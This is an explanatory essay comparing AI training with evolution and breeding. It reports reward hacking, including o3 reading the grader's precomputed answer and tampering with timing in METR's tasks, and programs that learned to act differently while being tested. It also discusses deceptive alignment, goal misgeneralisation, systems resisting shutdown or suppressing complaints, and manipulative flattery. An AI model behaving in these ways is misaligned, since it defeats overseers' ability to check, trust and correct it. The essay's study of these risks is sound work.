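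The experiment is evidence that vulnerability can make a learner more flexible, but it didn't measure whether the learner felt anything. The danger was also mild, because it was only a learning rate that the researchers had connected to the images and could reset at any time. A physical robot could suffer real damage, but its owner could still load a saved copy of its network into a new body. Animals have no backup, and it isn't clear how an engineer could give a program a comparable stake in its own survival without forbidding anyone to copy it.

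### Would a machine feel punished?

By Turing's definition, which doesn't require feelings, a language model that gets a low score has been punished. Whether a machine could have feelings depends on what feelings are, and there are broadly two views.

Functionalists hold that pain is any state that plays the role of pain. In an animal, that role includes taking over attention, competing with other goals, lasting after the injury and changing later behaviour. If a machine had states that did all this, being made of silicon would give a functionalist no reason to deny that it was in pain. The opposing view is that feelings depend on a body that has to keep itself alive. Damasio's work tends to support this view, though he and Man think that a suitable robot might qualify.

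On either view, a negative number in a training program is poor evidence of suffering. In GRPO, scores of 1 and 0 have exactly the same effect on the model as scores of 0 and −1, so developers could remove the negative scores by adding 1 to every score, without changing the training. A functionalist could say that the negative *advantage* is what hurts, since adding a constant doesn't remove it. But the program calculates the advantage after the model has finished its answer, and nothing in the network represents it at the time. The advantage changes the model without doing most of the other things that pain does.

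A trained model might still have pain-like states while it is running. In *Can LLMs Make Trade-offs Involving Stipulated Pain and Pleasure States?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues looked for behaviour that might suggest such states. They asked language models to win as many points as possible in a simple game, but told them that the highest-scoring option would cause them pain. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, mostly chose the points when the stated pain was mild but gave them up once it passed a certain intensity.

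Animals make similar trade-offs, which biologists treat as one sign that an animal feels pain rather than merely reacting by reflex. The evidence is weaker for a language model. A hermit crab that leaves its shell after an electric shock has experienced a real stimulus, but the models received only a sentence about pain. They had also learned from human writing in which people avoid severe pain and put up with mild pain, so they could make the same choices by imitation.

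In 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. In tests before release, the company had found a pattern of apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content, though it said it was highly uncertain whether its models had moral status. It had recorded what Claude wrote and which conversations it ended. Distress is one explanation for this behavior. Another is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and people who refuse such requests often write as if they were upset.

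## What is lost and gained when designers set the objective?

Nobody set a target for natural selection, but AI developers choose what their systems are scored on. Critics see several possible losses in this. A search with a fixed target may stop too early, and a score may reward the wrong thing. A single number may also be a poor substitute for an animal's many needs, and a goal supplied by an engineer may not be the machine's own.

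### Does a fixed target end the search?

Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution both makes organisms better at what they already do and keeps producing new ways to live. New ways of life appear because organisms escape competition by moving into empty niches, and because they change one another's surroundings. Organisms also don't have to be the best at anything, only good enough to survive and reproduce. Grass and grasshoppers both manage this, and it makes no sense to rank them on a single score.

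A developer's score ranks every candidate, so training discards whatever scores badly now, including candidates that might have led to better ones later. Novelty search, which has no target score, gives good experimental support for this worry because it outperformed a search guided by a misleading score in an enclosed maze. But removing the target isn't enough to sustain innovation, since no digital world has kept producing new things as life on Earth has.

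Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that a simple, fixed objective can produce a great variety of abilities if the world is rich enough. They imagine a machine that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To get more pebbles, it might have to understand tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually run a company. There is always another pebble to collect, so the search need not end.

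One real example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose only reward in Go was 1 for winning a game and −1 for losing it. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, though nobody had rewarded either. Because it learned by playing against itself, the goal stayed the same but became harder to reach as it improved.

AlphaZero shows that one unchanging reward can produce many skills, but they were all skills at a board game, and the pebble collector is only a thought experiment. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the general claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless". The complaint has some force because it is hard to think of a result that would prove Silver and colleagues wrong. They accept that the necessary learning methods may not exist yet and that learning will fail in some environments, so a failure could be explained in either way.

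However, evolution's search isn't directed at intelligence. Tapeworms, for example, lost the guts their ancestors had because they absorb food that their hosts have digested. A developer who wants a machine that proves theorems loses little by setting an objective that rules out the equivalent of tapeworms. A developer who doesn't know what intelligence consists of loses more, because they can't write a good score for it.

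### When a high score is not success

A lion will eventually catch a gazelle that overestimates its own speed. A trained system, however, only has to satisfy its score, which may not match what people want. When a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking.

In 2016, OpenAI described a program it had trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap so that they had reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. The training had raised the score as intended, but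 the developers had assumed that a higher score would go with progress round the course, as it does for most human players.

Language models now do similar things with the programs that grade them. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had gamed the score in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) at one set of research tasks. In one attempt, o3 had to write a faster program but instead found the correct answer that the grader had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. On a broader set of software tasks, METR found such behaviour in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR thought the rate was lower partly because o3 usually couldn't see the scoring code in these tasks, as it could in the first set. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such a solution was what the user wanted, it said no every time, so it probably hadn't misunderstood the task.

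Experiments by Højmark and colleagues in 2026 support the same conclusion. As training went on, o3 increasingly did whatever it predicted the grader would reward. Whether such habits spread into wider misconduct is a separate question.

A score can also come from a second network that estimates which answers people will like. Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, cites work by Gao and colleagues showing that as training pushes this estimate up, true quality first rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues used a larger network to stand in for true quality. When they drew many answers and kept the one with the highest estimate, true quality changed by about

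*d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the networks. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, true quality peaks at a gain of 2.5 when *d* is 5. By the time *d* reaches 10, the whole gain has gone, although the estimate is still rising.

Zare concludes that developers should stop writing objectives, and proposes that programs instead compete for energy in a simulated world and disappear if they run out. Zare claims this would make it impossible for programs to game human intentions, because there would be no reward to exploit. But the proposal is theoretical, and Zare accepts that its equation for gaining and losing energy is a designed criterion. Programs could exploit that equation too. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, once tried to remove mutations that made programs copy themselves faster, by testing each mutant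 in a separate environment. The programs evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves during it.

Natural selection acts against organisms only when they fail to leave descendants. A cuckoo chick that tricks a warbler into feeding it passes this test. A lineage can't fake having descendants, but selecting only for persistence would do little for someone who wants honest or helpful machines.

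### Measured consequences as rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, who also co-wrote *Reward is enough*, propose making rewards depend on real-world results again. They object to training in which an expert judges a system's answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. A rater who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will taste, and will probably mark down a good idea that looks odd. Silver and Sutton would base the reward on how the cake tastes to someone who eats it.

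They call such rewards grounded because they come from measured events, such as exam results or the strength of a new material. People would still choose which events counted. If a user asked to get fitter, a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would then report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the mixture. A fast inner loop would learn from the measurements, while a slower outer loop would adjust the reward to increase the user's satisfaction. A little human feedback could therefore direct a great deal of learning.

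Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a bad objective if a system's reward changed in response to their concerns. For example, a factory system rewarded for making paperclips would get a different reward once people showed concern, before it had used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to intervene when systems act alone for long periods.

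Grounding fixes only part of the problem, because a measurement is still a proxy. Exercise lowers a person's resting heart rate, but so do some drugs. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes accepts that learning from experience could produce very capable systems, but denies that this plan would keep them under control. A system that ultimately depends on a user's reported satisfaction can raise it by helping, flattering or pressuring the user. If the system could foresee that complaints would change its reward, it might also have a reason to prevent them. The plan therefore works best where people can see the results themselves and the system has little influence over their opinion.

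### One reward or many drives

To keep its hunger low, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead thieves. In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues argue that all these abilities serve that single reward, and that many other rewards, such as less pain or more offspring, would call for much the same ones.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) accepts this for learning and imitation but objects to reducing all reward to one number. An animal must respond to pain at once but can leave hunger for hours or days. Even the need for salt involves taste, signals from the gut and sensors that track the concentration of the blood. The brain may compare food and water on a common scale, but their relative values change whenever the animal gets hungry or thirsty.

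They also have a mathematical objection to adding up weighted objectives. Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes:

| Route | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 0 |
| Footpath | 0 | 10 |
| Back streets | 4 | 4 |

Suppose speed has weight *w* and safety has weight 1 − *w*. The motorway then scores 10*w*, the footpath 10(1 − *w*) and the back streets 4. For any *w*, the motorway or the footpath scores at least 5, so the robot never takes the back streets, even if its owner would much prefer that compromise.

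This rules out weighted sums, but other ways of combining the marks into a single number can still work. If the owner multiplies speed by safety at the end of each trip, the back streets score 16 and the other routes score 0. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent some preferences, such as putting safety first and using comfort only to break ties. If both have whole-number marks from 0 to 10, the formula 11 × safety + comfort can represent this preference, because one extra mark for safety outweighs any difference in comfort. But if safety can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no fixed weight is large enough. Real measurements have limited precision, so this matters more in theory than in engineering.

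The practical case for separate scores is better. People disagree about what matters, and they change their minds. A system that has learned about safety and speed separately can adapt quickly when its owner wants a different balance. After an accident, its owner can also see which trade-off it made. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which a system works out the best behaviour for many possible balances, people choose one, and they later review the results. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. A system that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production should recognise its uncertainty and ask someone or shut down. They admit that a very capable system might deceive the people reviewing it.

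Both sides cite evolution. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as a single reward that could have driven natural intelligence, while Vamplew and colleagues reply that no animal pursues it directly and that every animal has many drives. The two claims are compatible, since an outer loop with one measure of success can produce an inner loop with many rewards, as it did in experiments by Singh and colleagues. A designer can write these rewards or use a search to find them. Vamplew and colleagues think writing them is usually easier, and the effort of searching for rewards supports this when people know what they want.

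### Does a goal have to be one's own?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, co-wrote both *Reward is enough* and the "Era of Experience" proposal. In 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence" and that language models lack one. In his view, they learn what a person wrote in some situation, and predicting the next word isn't a goal because the prediction doesn't affect what comes next. He also argued that a model has nothing to check its reply against, because the text doesn't establish which reply would have been right.

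Patel objected that a model must have had the goal of solving the problems if it reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thought the physical world was different because a learner there has to discover what its actions lead to. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he called language models an amazing breakthrough but put skill with language at "20 percent or a quarter" of intelligence. His main complaint there was that the models' weights stop changing once people start to use them.

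Sutton's point about goals is fair for pretraining but weaker for models also trained with reinforcement learning, because the reward distinguishes better answers from worse ones. He also doesn't mind who supplies the goal. "The reward function is arbitrary", he told Patel. The reward could be winning for a chess program, getting nuts for a squirrel, and pleasure and the avoidance of pain for animals in general, perhaps with something added for understanding the world better. If he is right, a machine loses nothing when a designer sets its objective.

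Enactivists, a group of philosophers and biologists that includes Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson, think the source of the goal matters a great deal. Like Hamidi and Deacon, they trace purposes to the way living things keep rebuilding themselves. When a bacterium swims towards sugar, the sugar counts as food only because the bacterium needs it to keep this process going. A chess program has no such process to maintain, so winning matters to its owners but not to the program. Ezequiel Di Paolo added that, to have purposes, an organism must also be able to detect that its condition is getting worse and respond before it dies.

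Functionalists reply that a goal, like pain, is whatever plays the right role, regardless of its origin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined someone who wants to survive in hibernation for several centuries and builds a robot to protect them. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans that its builder never thought of. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals aren't real because they derive from its builder's, then ours aren't real either, because we have much the same relationship to our genes.

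People also pursue goals that threaten their survival, as hunger strikers do. Enactivists can answer that a person maintains habits and a social identity as well as a body, and that the habits and identity create purposes of their own. This is plausible, but it weakens the case against machines. If habits can support purposes without keeping anything alive, it is less obvious why a machine would need a metabolism to have purposes.

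The disagreement matters for whether a machine's success or failure can ever be good or bad for the machine itself. The proposals for self-maintaining robots are based on the assumption that it can. The disagreement matters much less for what a machine can do, since AlphaZero plays superbly with nothing at stake. A machine that had to keep itself going would also have a reason to resist being switched off, so developers may be better off not copying this feature of life.

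### What designers gain

The most obvious gain is speed. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, started from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had built up over many years. Silver and Sutton report that it then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning. Sutton told Patel that every child has to learn about the world from scratch, whereas developers can copy what one machine has learned into the next.

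Developers can also reward an ability that natural selection never favoured for its own sake. They can reward correct mathematical proofs, for example. Proving theorems did not help our ancestors have more children, so evolution produced that ability only as a by-product of something else.

Designers can also go back and correct a mistake. In mammals, a nerve that controls the voice box runs down from the brain into the chest, loops around an artery and returns up the neck. In a giraffe, the detour is several metres long. The route was short in our fish-like ancestors, and natural selection could only lengthen it as necks grew. An engineer could reroute the nerve in the next version, or return to an earlier version if the change failed. But designers must first notice the fault, which is hard in a neural network. Researchers needed a specially designed experiment to show how much o3's behaviour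 depended on its grader.

Finally, developers don't need deaths on the scale that evolution involved. In a stable population, each pair of fish leaves on average two offspring that survive to breed. If a female lays a million eggs in her life, 999,998 of the young die before breeding, many of them starved or eaten. Selection in principle needs only differences in the number of offspring, but in the wild much of it has worked through deaths like these. Gradient descent improves a single network without killing anything. This advantage would shrink if the systems could suffer, and it might disappear in a faithful rerun of evolution, where simulated animals would presumably also go hungry and get eaten.

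### Selective breeding as a middle case

Animal breeders choose a target, as engineers do, but must work with inherited variation, as evolution does. A critic of the usual comparison with wild evolution argued in 2026 that AI training is closer to breeding. A breeder decides which conditions an animal will face and which behaviour to select for, much as developers choose a model's training text, tasks and rewards. People bred dogs to behave well around humans, so it makes more sense to ask whether dogs behave well than whether they pursue reproductive success. Most dogs do behave well, which is mildly encouraging for AI.

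By the same argument, training has two advantages over breeding. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, whereas a breeder has to wait for a useful variant to appear. A language model can also describe in detail what people want from a companion, an idea that no dog's genome contains. But a model can understand what people want without being motivated by it, and even a devoted dog might remake the world to suit dogs if it became vastly more intelligent than us.

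In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farm foxes in Siberia, selecting them for tameness alone. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the project with him, reported in 1999 that they had usually let no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females breed. By the formula used earlier, keeping 5 per cent supplies up to 4.3 bits of information a generation, compared with one bit when half survive. The tamest class of foxes, which whimpered for attention and licked people like dogs, made up 18 per cent of the pups by the tenth generation, 35 per cent by the twentieth and 70 to 80 per cent by the time of her report.

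Some of the foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails and white patches, which nobody had selected for. For decades, biologists cited this as evidence that breeding for tameness brings a set of other changes with it. In 2020, Kathryn Lord, Elinor Karlsson and colleagues challenged that conclusion. They traced the foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding them since the late nineteenth century, and found photographs from the 1920s of friendly foxes with white patches. Some of the supposed side effects were therefore older than the experiment. The evidence that selection made the foxes tamer is much stronger, because Belyaev's team also kept foxes that they hadn't selected for tameness. The experiment is still good evidence that a designer can change behaviour quickly, but weaker evidence that doing so has predictable side effects.

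William Muir's work with hens shows how much the results of breeding depend on whether the breeder compares individual hens or whole cages. Egg farmers kept several hens in each cage, where the birds often pecked one another to death. A hen can lay many eggs by bullying its neighbours. Suppose that in one cage of nine, a bully lays 300 eggs a year and the other eight lay 100 each, while in another cage all nine lay 240 each. A breeder who picks the best individual layer picks the bully, even though its cage produces only 1,100 eggs a year and the peaceful cage produces 2,160.

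Muir kept families of hens together and selected or rejected each family as a group. He reported in 1996 that the annual death rate in the group cages fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the fourth, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237 a year, mainly because the hens lived longer. Hens from a commercial line selected for individual output died at far higher rates in similar cages.

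Both methods select for egg production, so a breeder who chose the right target would still have had no warning about the bullies. Developers face a similar choice when several AI agents work on one project. If they score each agent on its own output, they may favour one that gets ahead by obstructing the others. Scoring the whole team avoids this but makes it harder to tell which agents did the work.

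## Does the gap between human wants and reproductive success predict what AI will want?

Breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs got more eggs, but they also got hens that pecked their neighbours to death. Some AI safety researchers expect a deeper failure in AI, and their best-known evidence is human evolution. They expect a system to score well throughout training and then turn out to want something its developers never intended.

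### The warning in premises

The argument has three premises:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever raised inclusive fitness.
2. The people it produced want other things, and pursue them even when this leaves them with fewer descendants.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in whatever respect caused that gap.

If all three are true, training a system for one objective may produce a system that pursues another.

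Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made an early version of the argument in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). He imagined a human engineer who had just built a creature that could plan. The engineer would replace the creature's cravings with a single statement that fatty food and sex usually raise fitness, and let it reason from there. Such a creature wouldn't have the "obvious failure mode where it invents condoms". Evolution left the cravings in place, and people later learned to satisfy them without the consequences that had made the cravings useful.

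Some people draw much stronger conclusions from this than others. Nate Soares separates two conclusions in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that humans regularly trade fitness away for other things. The second is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that we value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The second conclusion requires more than the three premises. The gap would also have to be large and affect things we care about, and developers would have to miss it or fail to close it.

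### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

Hubinger and colleagues give the most careful version. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, since it searches through possible parameters. The quantity it uses to choose between them is called the base objective.

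Gradient descent may find a network that itself does a search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking one. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and call the objective that guides its search the mesa-objective. Developers write only the base objective, which is used to score the network during training. The mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good scores.

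Training can't tell two objectives apart if they always agree. Suppose every door in the training mazes is red. The two objectives

O_base = 1 for reaching a door, otherwise 0

O_alt = 1 for reaching something red, otherwise 0

then give identical scores in every maze. They differ only when the network meets a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. A network that still heads for doors is robustly aligned, and one that heads for red things is pseudo-aligned. The inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective. The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match what the developers meant, which is where OpenAI's boat race went wrong.

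In this scheme, evolution is a base optimiser and human brains are mesa-optimisers. The paper hedges this comparison heavily, because a trained network need not contain any search at all and the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers are very poorly understood. The paper also suggests that the human case may be unusually bad. Early humans could not learn about DNA from anything they saw or heard, so a brain that pursued genetic fitness would have needed an inborn model of genes. Food and pain are much easier to represent.

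The paper's most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the base objective and pursues it only as a means to something else. Human evolution offers no precedent for this, because none of our ancestors pursued reproductive success in order to keep natural selection from changing their desires. Arguments for deceptive alignment therefore need a different basis.

### Squirrels, sugar and superintelligence

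Yudkowsky and Soares give the strong version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that an AI far more capable than people, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, starts with squirrels, which hide nuts because they have an urge to, probably without knowing that winter is coming. A squirrel that stored food as part of a plan to pass on its genes might do better. But such a plan requires a brain with concepts of winter, eating and mating, and squirrels had to survive many winters before a brain like that could evolve.

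Evolution could connect pleasure to the taste of sugar far more easily than to a concept of nutrition, so sweetness became a proxy for nutrition. The two used to go together, but modern food has broken the connection.

Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent, like natural selection, takes whichever mechanism improves behaviour most easily. Their example is chatbots that flatter people even when this feeds a delusion, as though training had produced an urge to flatter instead of a wish to help. They compare developers to natural selection rather than to engineers, because developers select for behaviour without knowing what inside the system produces it. They expect a superintelligence to inherit a jumble of such drives and pursue something that looks pointless to us, causing human extinction as a side effect.

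The philosopher William MacAskill objects that developers have tools evolution lacked. They can watch a system in many chosen situations, adjust it in detail, look inside it to some extent, and avoid rewarding a desire to gain power. Defenders of the book answer that some faults may appear only when a system has options that no test can offer. For example, telling a man that he was emperor of the galaxy wouldn't show how he would behave as emperor, because he wouldn't believe it. This difficulty is serious, but it comes from the limits of testing and would be just as serious if humans maximised fitness perfectly.

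### Do people act against their reproductive interests?

The second premise is about what people do, so it can be tested with data. The United Nations estimates that women had 2.25 children each on average in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990. In South Korea the average was 0.75. At that rate, 100 people would have about 38 children, 14 grandchildren and 5 great-grandchildren. South Koreans are richer and healthier than almost any population in history, so they have the means to raise more children.

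Small families might still be good for fitness in the long run, if a few well-provided children go on to have more descendants than many poor ones. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012 with records of 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, following their descendants over four generations. Low fertility predicted greater educational and economic success for descendants, but not a larger number of them.

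Wealth and reproduction used to go together more reliably. Gregory Clark and Gillian Hamilton found from English wills of around 1600 that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. Swedish men born between 1940 and 1970 still had more children if they earned more over their lives. But hardly anyone treats money as a means to having descendants. *A lot of people want kids*, from the same supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that sperm banks pay their donors rather than charging them. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a man who had fathered at least 550 children to stop donating sperm to new parents. Few men want that much reproductive success, though his case shows that it is available to an ordinary man.

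Other animals show similar mismatches. Male jewel beetles in Western Australia tried to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose brown, dimpled glass resembled a very large female. Beetles have neither contraception nor culture, which suggests that these mismatches have a simple, general cause: selection builds in a response to a cue, and then the surroundings change.

There is evidence on the other side too. Most people have children or want them. In a survey of adults in Michigan published in 2022, about 22 per cent neither had children nor wanted any. People also limited their families before modern contraception, and seem always to have weighed children against other things. Anthropologists who studied the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers generally raise fewer children than farmers, whose children soon become useful workers.

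Some critics go further and call humans evolution's great success, since there are more than eight billion of us and fewer than 300,000 chimpanzees. But selection favours variants that do better than their rivals, not large populations as such, and it can do so while a species shrinks. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces a child's DNA with other molecules and makes the child immune to all disease. They expect many parents would accept it, because parents love their children and not their children's genes. This is plausible, but it is a guess about a technology that doesn't exist.

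Selection is also still under way, since only two or three generations have grown up since the contraceptive pill arrived. If the desire for a large family is partly heritable, it will become more common. Today's birth rates may therefore reflect a sudden change to which people haven't yet adapted. The premise is true in the modest sense that people don't maximise fitness and, in rich countries, fall far short of doing so. But it is an exaggeration to say that our desires no longer have anything to do with reproduction.

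People can also repair a mismatch when they notice one. Yudkowsky and Soares use sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, as an example of how far human tastes have strayed from reproductive success. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that sweeteners may help fitness by letting people enjoy sweetness without the obesity that too much sugar causes.

### Was fitness ever the target?

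The first premise can also be disputed. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the obvious objection that evolution is not a person and has no goals. The essay acknowledges that this by itself doesn't weaken the argument much, because a loss function has no goals either, and the two can be compared without assuming that either does.

The writer Kaj Sotala has a more interesting version of the objection. He argues that selection acts on particular traits, and fitness only measures how strongly. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths, of which 36 are pale, 48 intermediate and 16 dark. The breeder lets all the pale ones breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate and half of the dark. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm to the next generation, each copy of the gene variant for paleness leaves 45 copies of itself on average, and each copy of the variant for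 darkness leaves 32.5. Those numbers are the variants' fitness, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was breeding for fitness rather than for paleness.

In the wild, the trait that selection favours keeps changing. England's peppered moths became darker when soot blackened the trees, and paler again when the air improved. Sotala concludes that selection gave people a mixture of desires, for sex, children, company and much else, and that people still have all of them. If so, developers who consistently train a system for one thing should expect it to keep pursuing that thing, perhaps more reliably than people pursue parenthood.

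One reply is that the moths didn't change colour at random. Dark moths spread when darkness helped them survive and breed, and pale moths spread when paleness did, so selection consistently favoured reproduction rather than a particular colour. Sotala's description also fits the warning, which is that people's old desires persist while the effects of those desires change.

In the discussion of his essay, Sotala agreed that a drive keeps operating whatever it was originally for, and that a trained system's behaviour might therefore depart from its developers' intentions in new conditions. He rejected the further claim that the human case shows this departure would be catastrophic. He seems right to reject it, because how far behaviour departs depends on which drives a system has and how much its circumstances change, and we can learn little about either from a single species.

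### A person's upbringing as the closer comparison

Pope disputes the third premise. Like Byrnes, he thinks training an AI is more like raising a child than evolving a species. Evolution shaped only a learning process and a set of reward circuits. Each person's values then grew out of experience, so someone who wants to know how rewards turn into values should study children.

Pope also objects to the common view that humans were trained on the savannah and then placed in the modern world. People alive today learned from modern surroundings, as their ancestors learned from ancient ones. He treats the two groups as separate training runs of the same system, so a difference between them doesn't show what happens when one trained system moves to new conditions.

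Comparing AI training with a person's upbringing leads to milder conclusions. People who grew up with dogs and loved them don't want a world without dogs, and Pope doubts that giving such people great power would change this. He doesn't claim that people pursue the reward signal itself. Most people wouldn't press a button that would flood their brain with reward but kill a relative. So on this comparison too, a learner can end up wanting something other than its reward, but what it wants is recognisably connected to what it found rewarding. In 2022 Pope gave human learning about 60 per cent of the weight in his thinking about this question, evolution about 4 per cent, and everything else 36 per cent. He later shifted much of that weight to results from machine learning.

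Pope's best argument is that no early human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none could have valued it. Since people didn't vary in how much they valued it, selection couldn't make them value it more, just as it can't lengthen wolves' legs if every wolf's legs are the same length. A language model, by contrast, learns a great deal from people's writing about what they value, so training could base its motives on those values.

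Early humans did have ideas close to reproductive success, such as the strength of a family or the number of one's grandchildren, and some people still care about these. More importantly, having a concept of something makes it possible to value it but doesn't make that likely. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that training data often fit "do what helps" and "do what makes people say you helped" equally well. A model may understand both, as o3 apparently did when it cheated on METR's tasks.

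Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Pope that the two processes differ. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of their supplement, stresses that gradient descent can encode much more than natural selection could, and cautions readers against broad biological analogies. But they draw the opposite lesson from Pope, that a process so unlike evolution, working on data so unlike a life among other hunter-gatherers, should produce motives even less like ours. The objection therefore weakens the human example as evidence of either danger or safety.

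Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares training to growing up. In later writing, he keeps the worry but applies it to the reward function. He imagines evolution as a programmer called Ev, who gives people two sensible drives, a taste for sweet things and an urge to explore. People then learn, build a world of ice cream and video games, and do things that Ev never foresaw. Ev stands for the engineers who write a reward function, so the lesson for developers is that even a well-chosen reward can have surprising results once a capable learner has had time to act on it.

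### The sudden rise of human abilities

Some people draw a second warning from evolution, which Soares has called the "sharp left turn". Human abilities grew enormously in a few tens of thousands of years, far too quickly for selection to align our desires with reproductive success. An AI's abilities might likewise grow suddenly while the training that had kept its behaviour acceptable stopped working.

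Pope's reply won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. As *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* observes, he claims that human history supports no side, including his own, because we know what caused the jump and AI training has no counterpart to that cause.

The cause was culture, which preserves learning that would otherwise be lost at death. Pope assumes, conservatively in his view, that a brain makes two small updates a second. That is about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which selection takes one step. If culture preserved even one part in 10,000 of this learning, he calculates, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. The exact ratio means little, since an update in one brain and a generation of selection aren't the same unit. But the explanation fits what we know of manioc and mathematics,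 which spread by teaching.

AI developers have no such unused reserve. They put most of their computation into one large model and keep it, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result, and then making one small change to the design. Even in research on nested loops, the imbalance between the inner and outer loops is slight. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning used between 10 and 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

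Pope still thinks AI could improve very fast in other ways, such as by doing AI research or seeking out its own training data. He considers seeking out data the riskier of the two for a system's values, because current models get their aims mostly from their data. His argument removes evolution as a reason to expect a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Such a jump could still happen, but evidence about it would have to come from studying AI.

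### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist objects to the warning because engineers train systems for very specific tasks all the time, and get systems that do those tasks. It is an open question whether such systems will still do them in conditions that training didn't cover. Researchers have tested this on small networks since 2021.

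Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level, avoids monsters and pits, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the network still crossed the level skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

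Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but gets little reward because it acts as though it were pursuing something else. This differs from a system losing its abilities and becoming helpless. The formal definition compares two explanations of the same behaviour: that the system is pursuing a goal, and that it is following a fixed set of moves regardless of what they achieve. Suppose a player moves right ten times in a row, past a coin. A player choosing at random among four moves would do this about once in a million attempts. A player trying to reach the right-hand end, and making the appropriate move 90 per cent of the time, would do it in about 35 per cent of attempts. The goal has misgeneralised if the behaviour is better explained by the pursuit of a goal and the reward is low.

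Raw scores can hide the effect, because a player heading right sometimes runs into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard network got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, but a network playing with an invisible coin would have touched it in 55.50 per cent.

Networks failed in similar ways in games other than CoinRun. Those trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When a network trained to reach a yellow line was given a red line and a yellow gem instead, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. In another game, the player needed keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the network often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

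Langosco and colleagues compare these networks with people who care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. The experiments are good evidence for the third premise because they show gradient descent settling on a proxy under the same two conditions as evolution, namely that the proxy coincided with the target in training and was easier to learn. They don't show that the networks wanted anything, or that they searched for plans as a mesa-optimiser does. The part of the CoinRun network that chose moves had learned to go right, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to assign a high value to a location, so it is doubtful that the network had a single goal.

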